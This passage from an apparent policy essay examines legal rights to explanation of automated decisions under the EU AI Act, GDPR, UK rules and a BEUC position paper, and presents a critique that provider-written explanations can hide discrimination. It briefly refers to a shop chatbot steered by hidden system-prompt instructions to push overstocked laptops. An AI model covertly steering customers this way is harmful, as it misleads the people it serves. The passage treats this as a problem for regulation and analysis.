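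The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a bank could keep using a 2026 credit-scoring system without ever having to give explanations under Article 86. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

**Data protection law in the EU.** The GDPR is more useful for now. It covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. People can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences, which correspond to causal and precautionary annotations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment also suggests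 that it may be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. The laptop chatbot's note about film editing is similar, in that it shows how a differently worded question would have changed the answer.

A company can't avoid these duties just by leaving the final step to another business. Nannini describes a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that an automated credit score counts as a decision in itself if another company relies heavily on it.

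**Data protection law in the UK.** The UK replaced its version of these rules on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The new rules allow more automated decisions but require safeguards. Under the ICO's draft guidance from March, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), organisations have to explain the particular decision and can't just repeat a general description of the system. The explanation should cover the factors that contributed to the decision, the rationale and the effect on the person.

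For a loan, that might include what data the system used, which period it covered and what risks it identified. The first two come closest to an informative annotation, although they concern the person's data rather than the wording of a request. The organisation also has to explain how to challenge the decision, which none of the four annotation types covers. The draft recommends an audit trail of the main decision points. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why it rejected them. This is a better use of the proposal's list of alternatives than compiling one after the answer.

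None of these explanation rules covers the laptop recommendation, because the student makes the decision. They probably don't cover the mortgage recommendation either, for the same reason, although they would cover an automatic refusal of the loan. Consumer law may be more relevant to hidden sales instructions. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, mentions the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices as a possible remedy when AI-driven decisions involve misleading or aggressive practices.

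BEUC also wants businesses to explain high-risk decisions without waiting for a request. This is the strongest legal argument for attaching notes in advance, since people who don't suspect a problem won't ask. If a business believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to give its reasons for refusing within a short deadline. BEUC warns that without clear guidelines, the right to an explanation could become a formality that doesn't help anyone identify a breach of the law.

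### Explanations under the provider's control

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, criticise this whole approach. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see documents or data, from communication, in which an organisation describes what it keeps hidden. An organisation that only has to explain itself can choose what to reveal, and nobody outside can check its account. They argue such explanations also make secrecy look more acceptable, because opening the system seems unnecessary once somebody has explained it.

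They cite the Dutch tax authorities, whose algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background in checks on childcare benefits. Some of the wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims challenged the system, they learned that officials couldn't access its inputs. Officials reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so". A well-written note under each decision might have made the system look more reasonable without revealing the discrimination, which became visible only across many cases.

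The criticism applies to explanatory metadata. Four tidy notes could make a request for the shop's system prompt look excessive, even if the shop had chosen every word of them. Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw documents are harder to understand than explanations, but point out that most people don't need to interpret them alone. Journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can do it for them and test the official account against the documents.

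Busuioc and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act, and the law now provides for more outside scrutiny. The July 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and keep relevant data, and fine them for misleading replies. But the Office's powers mainly cover systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A laptop shop that uses another company's model would normally come under a national authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that only a few countries had told the Commission which authority to contact.

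The shop could also combine disclosure with explanation by linking its short causal note to the exact sentence about overstocked models, while keeping the rest of the prompt confidential. Readers could then compare the note with the instruction.
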